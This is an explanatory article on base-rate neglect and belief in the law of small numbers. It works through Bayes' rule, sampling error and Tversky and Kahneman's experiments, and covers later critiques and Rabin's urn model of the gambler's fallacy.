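# Base-rate neglect and belief in the law of small numbers: how people misjudge statistical evidence

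## What are the two errors, and what would correct reasoning give?

Base-rate neglect and belief in the law of small numbers are two common errors in judging statistical evidence. A base rate, or prevalence, is the share of a population that has a given property, such as the share of adults with diabetes or the share of card payments that are fraudulent. People commit base-rate neglect when they judge an individual case and give the base rate less weight than the rules of probability require, even if they do not ignore it entirely. Belief in the law of small numbers is the mistaken expectation that small samples resemble their population about as closely as large ones do. No such law exists, and the name is a play on the law of large numbers, a theorem about large samples only.

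The joke comes from Amos Tversky (1937–1996) and Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024), two Israeli psychologists whose long collaboration earned Kahneman a Nobel prize in economics in 2002. *Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2012) traces their research programme to a survey of 84 people at two psychology meetings in 1969. The survey led to their first joint article, which *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2002) describes as a study of the casual statistical judgments of researchers who knew their statistics well.

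The standard everyday example of base-rate neglect comes from *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), in which a former neighbour describes a man called Steve as shy, helpful and tidy, with a passion for detail and little interest in people. The question is whether Steve is a librarian or a farmer. He sounds like a librarian, but there are many more farmers than librarians, and that should affect the answer. Suppose a district has 2,000 farmers and 100 librarians, and the description fits 40% of the librarians but only 10% of the farmers. Then it fits 40 librarians and 200 farmers, so Steve is five times as likely to be a farmer. He would resemble a librarian just as strongly if the district had ten librarians or ten thousand, so anyone who answers by resemblance alone (Tversky and Kahneman call this representativeness) ignores how common each job is.

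The same article illustrates the error about small samples with a town that has two hospitals. About 45 babies are born each day in the larger one and about 15 in the smaller. Roughly half of all babies are boys, but the share varies from day to day. Over a year, which hospital has more days when over 60% of the babies are boys? The answer is the smaller one. If each birth is like the toss of a fair coin, at least 10 of the 15 babies there will be boys on about 15% of days, or roughly 55 days a year. At the larger hospital, at least 28 of the 45 will be boys on about 7% of days, or roughly 25 days a year. Someone who expects 15 births to split about as evenly as 45 would wrongly expect the two hospitals to have about the same number of these days.

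### From a test result to a probability

Suppose a factory has 1,000 machine parts, of which 20 are cracked, so the base rate of cracks is 2%. A detector flags 90% of the cracked parts (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones (its false-positive rate). Medical writers often give the specificity instead of the false-positive rate. Specificity is the share of non-cases that a test correctly passes, which is 90% here. If the detector flags a part, how likely is that part to be cracked?

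| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 flagged parts, 18 are cracked, or 15.5%. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, and it is the figure the inspector wants. The tempting answer, 90%, is the share of cracked parts that the detector flags (18 of 20). The detector wrongly flags only a tenth of the sound parts, but there are 980 of them, so the 98 false alarms far outnumber the 18 cracked parts it flags.

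Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth century, gives the same answer without a table. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 20:80, or 1:4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For the machine parts, the prior odds of a crack are 2:98. A flag is nine times more probable for a cracked part than for a sound one (90% against 10%), so the likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the prior odds by 9 gives posterior odds of 18:98, which is a probability of 18/(18 + 98), or 15.5% again. Doctors do the same calculation but call the prior and posterior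 odds the pretest and posttest odds. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) explains the steps to eye doctors, from the pretest probability to the pretest odds, then to the posttest odds and back to a probability.

The odds form separates two kinds of information. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, calls them base-rate information, about how things usually are, and diagnostic information, about how things appear in the case at hand. Base rates determine the prior odds, and the quality of the diagnostic information determines the likelihood ratio. A person who answers "90%" for the flagged part has in effect assumed even prior odds, since 1:1 multiplied by 9 is 9:1, or 90%. That answer would be right if half of the factory's parts were cracked.

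Textbooks more often write the rule in probabilities than in counts, and this makes the arithmetic harder. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, compare the two versions for an infection that 10% of people have. The test is positive for 60% of the infected and 20% of the others. In probabilities, the chance that a person with a positive result is infected is (0.1 × 0.6) divided by (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 25%. In counts, 6 infected and 18 uninfected people out of 100 test positive, so the chance is 6 out of 24.

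The table below shows how the same detector's results change with the factory's base rate. The figures are for 10,000 parts at each base rate, with the sensitivity fixed at 90% and the false-positive rate at 10%.

| Base rate of cracks | Cracked parts flagged | Sound parts flagged | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 90% |
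| 2% | 180 | 980 | 15.5% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% | 90% |

Statisticians generally treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, as the 2021 primer *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains, but predictive values vary with the prevalence of the condition in the group tested. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics*, a June 2026 paper, works through the example of a test for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, with a sensitivity of 79% and a false-positive rate of 20.5%. In a group where 8.4% of people have the condition, 1,000 tests give about 66 true alarms and 188 false ones, so the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is 26%. If only 10 of the 1,000 people had it, the same rates would give about 8 true alarms and 203 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 4%.

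The last column of the table shows accuracy, the share of all cases that a test or model classifies correctly. For the original batch of 1,000 parts, it is (18 + 882)/1,000, or 90%. Accuracy is 90% in every row, even though the share of alarms that are right ranges from nine in ten at one factory to fewer than one in a hundred at another. An inspector therefore cannot judge from accuracy alone how far to trust an alarm. Accuracy is also a poor guide to a test's usefulness when true cases are rare. A broken detector that never flagged anything would classify all 980 sound parts correctly and miss all 20 cracked ones. Its accuracy would be 98%, eight points higher than the working detector's.

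The working detector is still useful. Before the test, a part had a 2% chance of being cracked. A flag raises that chance almost eightfold, and 882 of the 884 parts without a flag are sound. An inspector who re-examines the 116 flagged parts by hand will find 18 of the 20 cracks with about an eighth of the labour of checking every part. It would be a mistake to scrap all 116 in the belief that nine in ten are cracked.

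### When a base rate may count for little

Bar-Hillel describes the base rate as an important guide unless the diagnostic information is "extremely good", and we can use Bayes' rule to work out how good that has to be. Suppose a better detector still flagged 90% of cracked parts but only one sound part in 10,000. Its likelihood ratio would be 9,000, so prior odds of 2:98 would become 18,000:98, a probability above 99% that a flagged part is cracked. An inspector using this detector could ignore the base rate and lose almost no accuracy. But the same evidence is less decisive when cracks are rarer. If only one part in 100,000 were cracked, the probability that a flagged part is cracked would be about 8%.

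Repeating a test adds as much evidence as the first result only if the errors of the two tests are independent. In that case, a second flag with the same likelihood ratio of 9 would raise the odds of a crack from 18:98 to 162:98, or a probability of 62%. But a detector that mistakes a harmless scratch for a crack will probably do so again on the second pass, so the second flag adds very little.

A base rate may also deserve little weight because it comes from the wrong population. The 2% figure applies to a part that the inspector takes at random from the batch, but not to one that a mechanic has pulled out of a rattling engine or one from a different furnace. Similarly, the national ratio of farmers to librarians is the right starting point for judging Steve if we know only his neighbour's description, but not if we met him at a librarians' conference. Koehler (1996) presses this objection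 in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, arguing that it is a mistake to apply Bayes' rule mechanically without checking its assumptions, and that many base rates outside the laboratory are ambiguous, unreliable or unstable. He adds that a base rate can be safe to ignore when it merely duplicates information the judge already has.

Koehler's points limit the cases in which a particular number applies. An inspector who has a randomly chosen part, a known base rate and a moderately accurate detector is still wrong to answer 90%.

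### How far a sample can stray

Base rates and error rates usually come from samples, and samples vary. If ten people each draw 50 parts from the same large stock, they will not all find the same number of cracks, even though nobody has made a mistake. Statisticians call these chance differences between samples from one population "sampling variation". The law of large numbers states that a sample average approaches the population average as the sample grows, but it does not guarantee that the average of a sample of ten will be close.

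The standard error puts a size on the variation. It is the typical size of the chance difference between a sample figure and the population figure. For a share, such as the share of boys among births or of voters for a candidate, the formula is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share in the population and n is the number of cases in the sample. In practice nobody knows p, and researchers put the sample's own share in its place. For p = 0.5 the results are as follows.

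| Sample size | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 |
| 40 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 |

Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times the data, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times the data. In the hospital problem, the standard error is about 13 percentage points for 15 births and about 7.5 for 45, so a day with 60% boys is well within ordinary variation at the small hospital and more unusual at the large one. Population size does not appear in the formula. As long as the sample is random and makes up only a small part of the population, a poll of 1,000 voters is about as precise for a large country as for a city. However, the standard error measures only chance error. If a pollster calls only people with landlines, making more calls will not correct the resulting bias.

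A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval runs from about two standard errors below the sample figure to two above it, and the method captures the population figure in about 95 samples out of 100. A poll of 1,000 people that finds 50% support has an interval of roughly 47% to 53%. With ten people, the same result would give an interval of about 19% to 81%, though the formula is only a rough approximation at that size. Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, recommend the interval as "a useful index of sampling variability", which they think people underestimate.

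Researchers also ask whether chance alone could account for a result. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Tversky and Kahneman imagine a psychologist who offers infants two toys and finds that four of the first five prefer the same one. Even if every infant chose at random, a split at least this uneven, in favour of either toy, would have a probability of 3/8, well above the 5% threshold.

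Small samples can also hide an effect that exists. Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when the effect is real and of a stated size. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's illustrations, a psychologist expects a correlation of 0.35 between students' need for achievement and their grades (a correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one). He looks up how many students he needs for a correlation of 0.35 to be significant, and recruits that number, 33. If the true correlation is 0.35, the correlation in his sample is about as likely to fall below that value as above it, and if it falls below, his result won't be significant. His power is therefore only about 50%. He would need roughly 60 students to raise it to 80%.

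A single judgment often depends on both sample size and base rates. Econlib, an online economics library, illustrates the law of small numbers with a mutual fund manager who has had three above-average years in a row. Suppose that 50 managers in 1,000 have real skill and beat the average in 70% of years, while the other 950 do so in 50% of years, by luck. About 17 of the skilled managers and 119 of the others will then have three good years in a row, so a manager with that record has about a 13% chance of being skilled. By Bayes' rule, each good year multiplies the odds of skill by 1.4. Three good years multiply them by only 2.7, which is not enough to outweigh prior odds of 5 to 95. Ten good years would multiply them by 29 and raise the probability to about 60%.

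## How badly do people, including scientists, misjudge small samples?

In 1969, Tversky and Kahneman surveyed people who should have been good at judging small samples. They handed out a questionnaire at a meeting of the Mathematical Psychology Group and at a session of the American Psychological Association. The questions were about decisions that research psychologists make all the time, such as how many subjects to run and how to interpret a failure to replicate a result. The median answers at the two meetings hardly differed, so the mathematical psychologists did no better than the rest.

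### The chance that a result will repeat

In one question, respondents imagined that an experiment on 20 subjects had confirmed their theory with a significant result (z = 2.23) and that they now had a reason to test 10 more subjects. They then estimated the probability that the 10 new subjects, analyzed alone, would give a significant result on a one-tailed test. The median estimate was 85%, but the right answer is about 48%. Only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%.

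The z value is the number of standard errors between the result and the value expected if there were no effect. A two-tailed test counts effects in either direction and requires a z of at least 1.96 in size. A one-tailed test counts only effects in the direction the theory predicts and requires a z of at least 1.645. Suppose the true effect is exactly as large as the one in the first 20 subjects. The new group has half as many subjects, so its standard error is √2 times as large, and the same effect amounts to only 2.23/√2, or 1.58, standard errors. The new group's z is as likely to fall below 1.58 as above it, so the probability that it reaches 1.645 is slightly below half, at 47.3%.

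Tversky and Kahneman prefer a calculation that allows for uncertainty about the true effect. It starts by treating every effect size as equally plausible, then uses the first result to work out which sizes are now likely. The true effect may be larger or smaller than the observed one, and these two possibilities nearly cancel out, which gives 47.8%. A researcher who had good reason to doubt the theory beforehand should estimate a lower probability.

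The 85% estimate would be right only if the true effect were about 1.7 times as large as the observed one, and a single significant result gives no reason to believe that. If the true effect equals the observed one, the second group would need about 29 subjects instead of 10 to have an 85% chance of a significant result. Even a full repeat with 20 subjects would have only about a 72% chance.

### What counts as a failed replication

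Another question concerns a doctoral student who has run a difficult experiment on 40 animals and measured many variables. The results are inconclusive except for one surprising comparison, with t = 2.70. (The t statistic is the same kind of ratio as z, with a standard error estimated from the sample.) Of 75 respondents, 66 said the student should repeat the study before publishing. This was sensible advice, because anyone who tests many variables will find a few significant results by luck. But the median respondent recommended only 20 animals for the repeat. If those 20 showed the same average effect and variability as the first 40, t would be 1.88, and the student's chance of a significant result would be only slightly better than even.

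Tversky and Kahneman had guessed that respondents would suggest about 20 animals, so they had prepared a follow-up question. They asked what the student should do if he had run 20 more animals and found an effect in the same direction that was not significant (t = 1.24). Nobody said he should pool the results and publish the conclusion as fact. Twenty-one respondents said he should run another group, 26 said he should report a tentative finding, and 30 said he should look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups.

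The difference between the two groups almost certainly needed no explanation. A test of it gives a t of only 0.53, well within the range of chance. The effect in the second group was about two-thirds as large as in the first, and pooling all 60 animals gives a t of about 2.9, higher than the original 2.70, so the second experiment had strengthened the student's case. A student who took the advice might compare the cages, the feed and the season, and with enough comparisons would probably find something that seemed to account for the gap. Tversky and Kahneman think this habit helps the belief survive, since a researcher who finds a cause for every discrepancy never sees sampling variation at work.

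The respondents judged other people's replications just as harshly. They were told that an investigator had reported a result they found implausible, with 15 subjects and t = 2.46, and that someone else had repeated the procedure with 15 subjects and found a non-significant effect in the same direction. They then gave the highest t in the second study that they would still call a failure to replicate. Most counted 1.70 as a failure, yet the two sets of data together give a t of about 3.0. The second 15 subjects made the finding less convincing to them as a separate study, although the same data would have made it more convincing if one investigator had run all 30.

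If readers insist that a replication be significant by itself, it often needs to be larger than the original study. The student who had tested 40 animals was advised to replicate with 20, but Tversky and Kahneman calculate that he would need about 50 to have a 90% chance of a t of at least 1.70, even if his first result was exactly right. Had his first t been 2.20 instead of 2.70, he would need about 75.

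The largest overestimate came in a question about correlations. A researcher measures 20 variables on 100 people and finds that 27 of the 190 correlations between pairs of variables are significant, and these 27 average 0.31. Respondents were asked how many of the 27 would be significant again if the researcher repeated the study with 40 people, and their median answer was 18.

With only 40 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be significant. That is the average of the original 27, so only about half of them (13 or 14) would be significant again even if every correlation came out exactly the same. Most would be smaller, because the 27 stood out from the 190 partly by chance. Tversky and Kahneman consider 8 to 10 significant correlations a generous estimate. At the 5% level, we would expect 9 or 10 significant correlations among 190 even if none of the variables were related, so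 some of the original 27 may have been due to chance alone.

Even someone who believed that small samples closely resemble their population should have given an answer below 18. If the researcher had picked 40 of the original 100 people at random and recalculated the correlations, fewer than 18 would have stayed significant, although the data came from the same people. The respondents seem to have expected the significance itself to carry over, as if it did not depend on the number of people measured.

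### From the questionnaire to research practice

Researchers may not plan real studies the way they answer a questionnaire. However, Tversky and Kahneman could also point to a 1962 survey in which the psychologist Jacob Cohen calculated the statistical power of the studies in one volume of the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology*. The average study had a 48% chance of detecting a medium effect and an 18% chance of detecting a small one. We would expect the 48% figure if psychologists looked for medium effects and, like the researcher with the 33 students, recruited just enough people to make the expected effect significant. It does not prove that they did, because a lack of money, time or subjects also keeps samples small.

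In *On the study of statistical intuitions* (1982), Kahneman and Tversky add that most psychologists choose their sample sizes by intuition but test for significance by calculation. The calculation protects them from announcing an effect based on only a few subjects, but choosing sample sizes by intuition can leave them with too few subjects to find an effect that exists.

The survey is weak evidence for such a famous claim. The respondents were whoever answered a questionnaire at two meetings, and for most questions the article gives only a median or a majority. Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the "belief in the law of small numbers?"*, calls the article "shockingly sparse on details" and adds that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever replicated it. Syed was the editor handling Hong and Feldman's proposal to replicate it, on a platform that reviews studies before data are collected.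 They planned to put reworded versions of the questions to lay people and to vary the sample sizes, which Tversky and Kahneman had not done. Syed accepted the plan in principle in June 2023, which shows that reviewers found the design sound but is not evidence for or against the original findings. A study of lay people would also leave open whether today's scientists would do better than those of 1969.

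### Samples of 10, 100 and 1,000

The survey used one sample size per question, so it could not show directly how much attention people pay to sample size. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective Probability*, tested this with students aged 15 to 18 at Israeli high schools. They told one group that about 1,000 babies are born each day in a region and asked on what percentage of days the number of boys would be up to 50, 50 to 150, 150 to 250, and so on up to more than 950. Other groups answered the same question for 100 babies or 10, with the categories scaled to match, so that for 10 babies each category was a single number of boys.

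The correct answers depend heavily on the number of births. With 10 births, exactly five will be boys on about 25% of days. With 1,000 births, between 450 and 550 will be boys on more than 99% of days. But the students' median estimates for 10, 100 and 1,000 births were practically the same. Kahneman and Tversky got the same result when they asked about a heartbeat type that 80% of newborns supposedly have, and about the average height of the men examined each day at an army induction centre. In all, nine groups took part, with an average of 62 students in each.

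The students' estimates were also far too spread out. For the births, they imply that the daily share of boys has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The correct figure is 15.8 points for 10 births and 1.6 points for 1,000. A spread of 22 points would be right for samples of about five babies, but the students' estimates were that spread out even for 1,000.

This fits poorly with the survey of psychologists, because belief in the law of small numbers should lead people to expect too little variation in small samples, and the students expected too much, even for 10 births. Kahneman and Tversky propose that people judge a sample by how closely it resembles the population. A sample of 60% boys resembles an evenly split population equally well whether it contains 10 babies or 1,000, so people who judge this way ignore sample size. This would explain why the students gave identical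 answers for the three sizes, but not why they expected so much variation.

### The hospital problem

Drawing up a whole distribution is an unfamiliar task, and the students may have found it confusing. Kahneman and Tversky therefore tried easier questions on 97 Stanford undergraduates who had no background in probability or statistics. Each student received a dollar for taking part and could earn another for a correct answer. One question, the problem of the two hospitals, asked whether the larger or the smaller hospital records more days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys.

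The right answer is the smaller hospital, with about 15% of days against 7% for the larger one. (Of the 32,768 equally likely orders of boys and girls in 15 births, 4,944 include at least 10 boys.) But only 10 of the 50 students who answered this version chose the smaller hospital. Twelve chose the larger, and 28 thought the two would record about the same number (within 5% of each other).

The students also answered two other questions of the same form. In one, an investigator works out the average word length on every page of a book, while another does so for the first line of every page. The students had to say who finds more averages of at least six letters, if the average for the whole book is four. In the other, one medical team measures three men a day and records the middle height, while another measures one man a day. Here they had to say which team records more days with a height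 above 5 feet 11 inches, an inch above the average for men. The right answer to both is again the smaller sample, because average word length varies more from line to line than from page to page, and the height of one man varies more than the middle height of three.

| Question | Chose the larger sample | Chose the smaller sample (correct) | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys in two hospitals | 12 | 10 | 28 |
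| Word length, pages or lines | 8 | 21 | 20 |
| Height, three men or one | 7 | 18 | 23 |

Altogether, 49 of these 147 answers were correct. That is exactly a third, as we would expect if the students had guessed among the three options. The other students answered reversed versions, where the larger sample is the right answer, such as which hospital has more days with fewer than 60% boys. They didn't favor the correct answer either.

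People also neglect sample size when they reason from a sample to the population it came from. Kahneman and Tversky described two large decks of cards to students. In deck A, two-thirds of the cards carry an X and one-third an O, and in deck B the proportions are reversed. Someone picks a deck at random and draws some cards from it, and the students judge how likely it is to be deck A. By Bayes' rule, each X doubles the odds in favour of deck A and each O halves them. Five Xs and one O therefore give odds of 16 to 1 (four net doublings), while forty Xs and twenty Os give odds of over a million to one (twenty net doublings). But the students who saw the six cards were more confident than those who saw the sixty. In every version of the problem, the median answer was close to the share of Xs in the sample.

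Students who had taken at least one statistics course made the same mistake. Kahneman and Tversky told 115 of them at the University of Michigan that American men average 5 feet 10 inches and women 5 feet 4 inches, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary) of about 2.5 inches. The students were to suppose that an investigator had picked either men or women at random and measured some of them. When the investigator measured one person, who was 5 feet 10, the median student gave odds of 8 to 1 that the investigator had picked men. When the investigator measured six people, who averaged 5 feet 8, the median odds were only 2.5 to 1, although the six people are stronger evidence. Kahneman and Tversky give the correct odds as 16 to 1 and 29 to 1, but the heights in the question imply about 18 to 1 for the single person and over 300 to 1 for the six, so the students were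 further off than Kahneman and Tversky reported.

### Do people really ignore sample size?

Other experiments had found better intuitions about sample size. Jacob Bernoulli, who proved the first version of the law of large numbers, told Leibniz that even the stupidest man knows by "some instinct of nature" that more observations make a conclusion safer. *Intuitions About Sample Size* (Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, 1997) reviews a good deal of evidence that he was right. For example, the child psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder showed children a box with a funnel at the top and two equal compartments below. From the age of 11 or 12, the children understood that a large number of balls would split more evenly between the compartments than a small number.

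Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer think the two groups of researchers asked different kinds of question. Some asked how close a single sample's average is likely to be to the population's, while others asked how widely the averages of many samples are spread. The hospital problem is of the second kind, because it is about all the days in a year. In 1977 the psychologists Jonathan Evans and A. E. Dusoir had simplified it by asking which hospital is more likely to find over 60% boys on one particular day. According to Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, people can answer this version with Bernoulli's instinct, the idea that larger samples are more accurate. But that idea is not enough to work out how a year of daily percentages will be distributed.

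They tested the proposal on 35 existing studies in which people chose between a larger sample, a smaller sample and no difference.

| Type of question | Number of studies | Median share correct | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample of each size | 6 | 76% | 56% to 87% |
| Many samples of each size | 29 | 33% | 7% to 59% |

They also found 35 studies that used other kinds of questions about single samples, such as how confident people were in an estimate. People largely neglected sample size in only four of these studies.

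The comparison has weaknesses. Only six studies are on the favourable side of the table, and all but one of the 35 were designed for other purposes, so they differed in more than the type of question. The team of Well, Pollatsek and Boyce, whose experiments were among the 35, had drawn the same distinction in 1990 and concluded that it did not explain their results. In another experiment, which compared three sample sizes instead of two, people did equally well on both types of question. The answer options also matter. When the psychologist Robert Reagan removed "about the same" from questions about many samples, the share of correct answers rose by over 30 percentage points, though guessing between two options would produce part of that rise.

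Keren and Lewis (2000), in *Even Bernoulli Might Have Been Wrong*, disputed the argument in a comment in the same journal. Sedlmeier (1998), in *The distribution matters*, had already tested it more directly by varying the type of question, and again found a substantial difference in the share of people who answered correctly. This is better evidence than the comparison of old studies, because those studies also differed in many other ways.

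Despite this distinction, the wrong answers are still wrong, because the two wordings of the hospital problem have the same solution for the same reason. If the smaller hospital is more likely to have an unusual day on any given date, it will have more unusual days in a year. Someone who gets the first version right and the second wrong has a sound intuition but has failed to apply it to the second.

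The psychologists at the 1969 meetings surely knew that 40 animals are better than 20, but they misjudged how much better. Bernoulli's instinct that larger samples are more accurate would not have helped them very much, because they needed to know how much more accurate. To find the chance that ten more subjects will give a significant result, a researcher has to know that the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and few people could work this out from everyday experience.

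Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer also suggest that the students in the 1972 study expected far too much variation at every sample size because people who try to imagine the averages of many samples imagine individual cases instead. Individual men vary in height much more than the averages of groups do, and they vary by the same amount however many of them we measure. An unpublished experiment by Sedlmeier supports this explanation. He asked 55 people to describe how the average heights of groups of soldiers would vary and 56 others to describe how the heights of individual soldiers would vary, each for groups of 20 and of 200. All four sets of answers were virtually identical. The explanation is less convincing for births, since a baby is either a boy or a girl and there is no range of values to imagine.

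### Learning from samples on a screen

If people have trouble imagining many samples, showing them some might help. Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022), in *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*, tried this with 100 people who had studied life or social sciences at university, most of them under 25. They did so because they suspected that poor intuitions about sample size were partly to blame for persistently low statistical power in published research. In 1989 Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer had repeated Cohen's survey of this research and found that power had not improved in 27 years, and later reviews had reached similar conclusions.

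Their participants played 80 rounds of a game. Each round began with a screen showing 10 pink dots for the scores of a control group and 10 blue dots for those of a treated group, with a bar at each group's average. In half of the rounds the treatment had no effect, and in the other half it raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly typical effect in psychology. Players could decide at once whether the treatment worked, or wait while the number of dots in each group doubled every two seconds, up to 320. They won points for correct answers and lost points for wrong ones, and the points were worth money.

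Answering early was risky because, with 10 dots per group, the treated group's average falls below the control group's in about a quarter of the rounds in which the treatment works. With 320 dots per group, this happens in fewer than one in 10,000 such rounds.

The players improved with practice, earning more in the last 20 rounds than in the first 20, although the improvement was clear in only one of the two batches of 50 people that Bishop and colleagues recruited. Of the 98 people in the main analysis, 37 reported afterwards that they had learned to wait for more dots or to trust the larger displays. In the last 20 rounds, these players earned more than the others, who seem to have kept judging by the gap between the two averages, however few dots there were.

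None of this carried over to a written quiz. Before and after the game, the participants answered six multiple-choice questions about sample size, including one modelled on the hospital problem. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 1.5 right answers on average. The participants averaged about 1.8 before the game and 1.7 after it. Even the 37 who had learned to wait did no better afterwards, averaging 1.9 compared with 2.3 before. Before the game, the participants got more than three of six basic probability questions right, so inattention or a general weakness with numbers cannot fully explain their low scores on sample size.

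This result does not show that such training is useless. The session took about an hour, nobody explained how the game related to the quiz, and a six-question test could easily miss a small improvement. But teachers who hope that watching simulated samples will be enough should be cautious, because people can learn to wait for more dots in a game without seeing that a small hospital has more unusual days for the same reason.

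Some of the wrong answers in the quiz were unexpectedly cautious. One question, about whether a group of kangaroos had been poisoned, came in two versions that differed only in sample size. The most common response to both was to ask for more data, which was right when the researcher had measured 10 animals, but with 160 the evidence was already overwhelming. In a similar pair of questions about archaeology, most people thought the evidence favoured neither of two populations, whether the samples were of 10 or 160. Belief in the law of small numbers should have made people too confident with 10, but these participants were too cautious with 160, as the Israeli students had been when they expected a thousand births to vary as much as ten.

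## What else follows from expecting small samples to be typical?

Suppose a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. The next flip is as likely to be heads as tails, but many people expect tails. Psychologists call this the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an outcome becomes less likely because it has just come up several times, even though each trial is independent of the ones before it. It follows from belief in the law of small numbers. Someone who is sure that ten flips will include about five heads, and who has already seen four, has to expect mostly tails from the other six.

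In their 1971 article, Tversky and Kahneman illustrated this with a question about IQ. The average IQ of a city's eighth-graders is 100, and a researcher picks 50 of them at random. The first child has an IQ of 150. What average should the researcher expect for all 50? The other 49 should still average 100, so the answer is 101. But when Abraham and Schulz put the question to 22 people in 1984, 13 answered 100 and only 3 answered 101, according to *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (Rabin, 2000). An answer of 100 makes sense only if the other children average about 99, offsetting the first child's high score.

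The economist Matthew Rabin, who wrote that paper, reviews a good deal of similar evidence. In two experiments, Rapoport and Budescu asked people to make up 150 results of a fair random process, such as tossing a coin. People repeated a result 46% of the time after it had occurred once, 38% after twice in a row and 30% after three or more times in a row. With a fair coin, the chance of a repeat is 50% in every case.

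The gambler's fallacy costs nothing when people guess a fair coin toss, because heads and tails are equally good guesses, but it does cost money in New Jersey's daily lottery. Players pick a three-digit number, and the winners share a fixed part of the stakes, so they earn more if few others chose the same number. Terrell (1994) found that the average payout was about $260, but numbers that had won in the previous week paid $349, which implies that about 25% fewer people than usual had bet on them. Only eight winning numbers repeated that quickly, but payouts were also above average for the 81 that repeated after one to eight weeks.

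In an unpublished 1987 experiment, Gold and Hester had students listen to the results of flipping a coin with one red side and one black side. After four reds in a row, each student could take 70 points or gamble on the next flip for 100. Of the students who needed red to win, 24 of 29 took the 70 points, compared with 8 of 30 of those who needed black. When there was a 24-minute break before the next flip, the difference shrank to 18 of 32 against 13 of 29. The students seem to have thought that black became less overdue during the break.

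### Rabin's urn

In Rabin's model, the same belief can also lead people to expect a streak to continue. An investor who sees a financial analyst do well two years running may conclude that the analyst is unusually skilled and expect a third good year.

Rabin's model describes an observer who watches a series of independent successes and failures, such as an analyst's good and bad years, in which the chance of success never changes. The observer applies Bayes' rule and starts with correct beliefs about how common good analysts are. His only mistake is to imagine that the results are drawn from a small urn and not put back. The urn holds successes and failures in proportion to the analyst's true rate, so if she succeeds half the time, an urn of four holds two of each. After one success, the urn has one success and two failures left, so the observer commits the gambler's fallacy and puts the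 chance of another good year at 1/3 instead of 1/2. With a very large urn, removing one result would hardly matter, and he would reason correctly. Rabin also assumes that the observer imagines a fresh urn after every two draws, so that it never runs out.

Now suppose the observer does not know the analyst's success rate. He thinks she is equally likely to be average, with a rate of 1/2, or good, with a rate of 3/4. A good analyst's urn of four holds three successes and one failure. The table compares the correct conclusion from two successes in two years with the one he draws.

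| | Correct reasoning | Observer with an urn of four |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a good analyst succeeds twice | 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 | 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 |
| Chance that an average analyst succeeds twice | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.25 | 3 |
| Probability that she is good | 69% | 75% |

The observer underestimates how often either kind of analyst has two good years, especially the average one. Taking out one success removes half of the successes in the average analyst's urn but only a third of those in a good analyst's. He therefore treats two good years as stronger evidence of skill than they are.

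The same observer can make both errors about the same analyst. After her first good year, he gives her a 53% chance of a second, when the right figure is 65%, because he thinks she has used up a success. After the second good year, he imagines a fresh urn and gives her a 69% chance of a third, when the right figure is 67%.

Rabin thinks a further consequence matters more for the economy. Suppose every analyst is average and the observer sees two years of results for a great many of them. A quarter will have two good years, a quarter two bad years, and half one of each. The observer expects two-thirds of average analysts to have mixed results, so half seems too few to him. But it is exactly what he would expect if half of the analysts were good and the other half were bad, with the bad ones succeeding 1/4 of the time. He concludes that none of them is average, and he may pay for the advice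 of those who seem good, although they are no more skilled than the rest.

Rabin points out that the urn also has some odd implications. Because a good analyst's urn of four holds only one failure, the observer thinks she cannot fail twice before he imagines a new urn. If he saw six good years followed by two bad ones, he would be certain that she was average, even though she had succeeded in exactly three-quarters of the years. Rabin doubts that such errors matter much in practice.

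Evidence that people read too much into short runs is thinner than the evidence for the gambler's fallacy. In a 1987 experiment by Camerer, students traded assets whose value depended on which of two urns a set of three balls had come from. One urn had twice as many black balls as red, and the other the reverse. When the three balls matched one urn's proportions, prices showed that traders were too confident in that urn, even after fifty rounds. But Camerer found no significant overconfidence when all three balls were the same colour, although Rabin's model predicts it there too. In *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, Benjamin (2018) reviews the experiments and concludes that people generally infer too little from evidence, even when samples are small.

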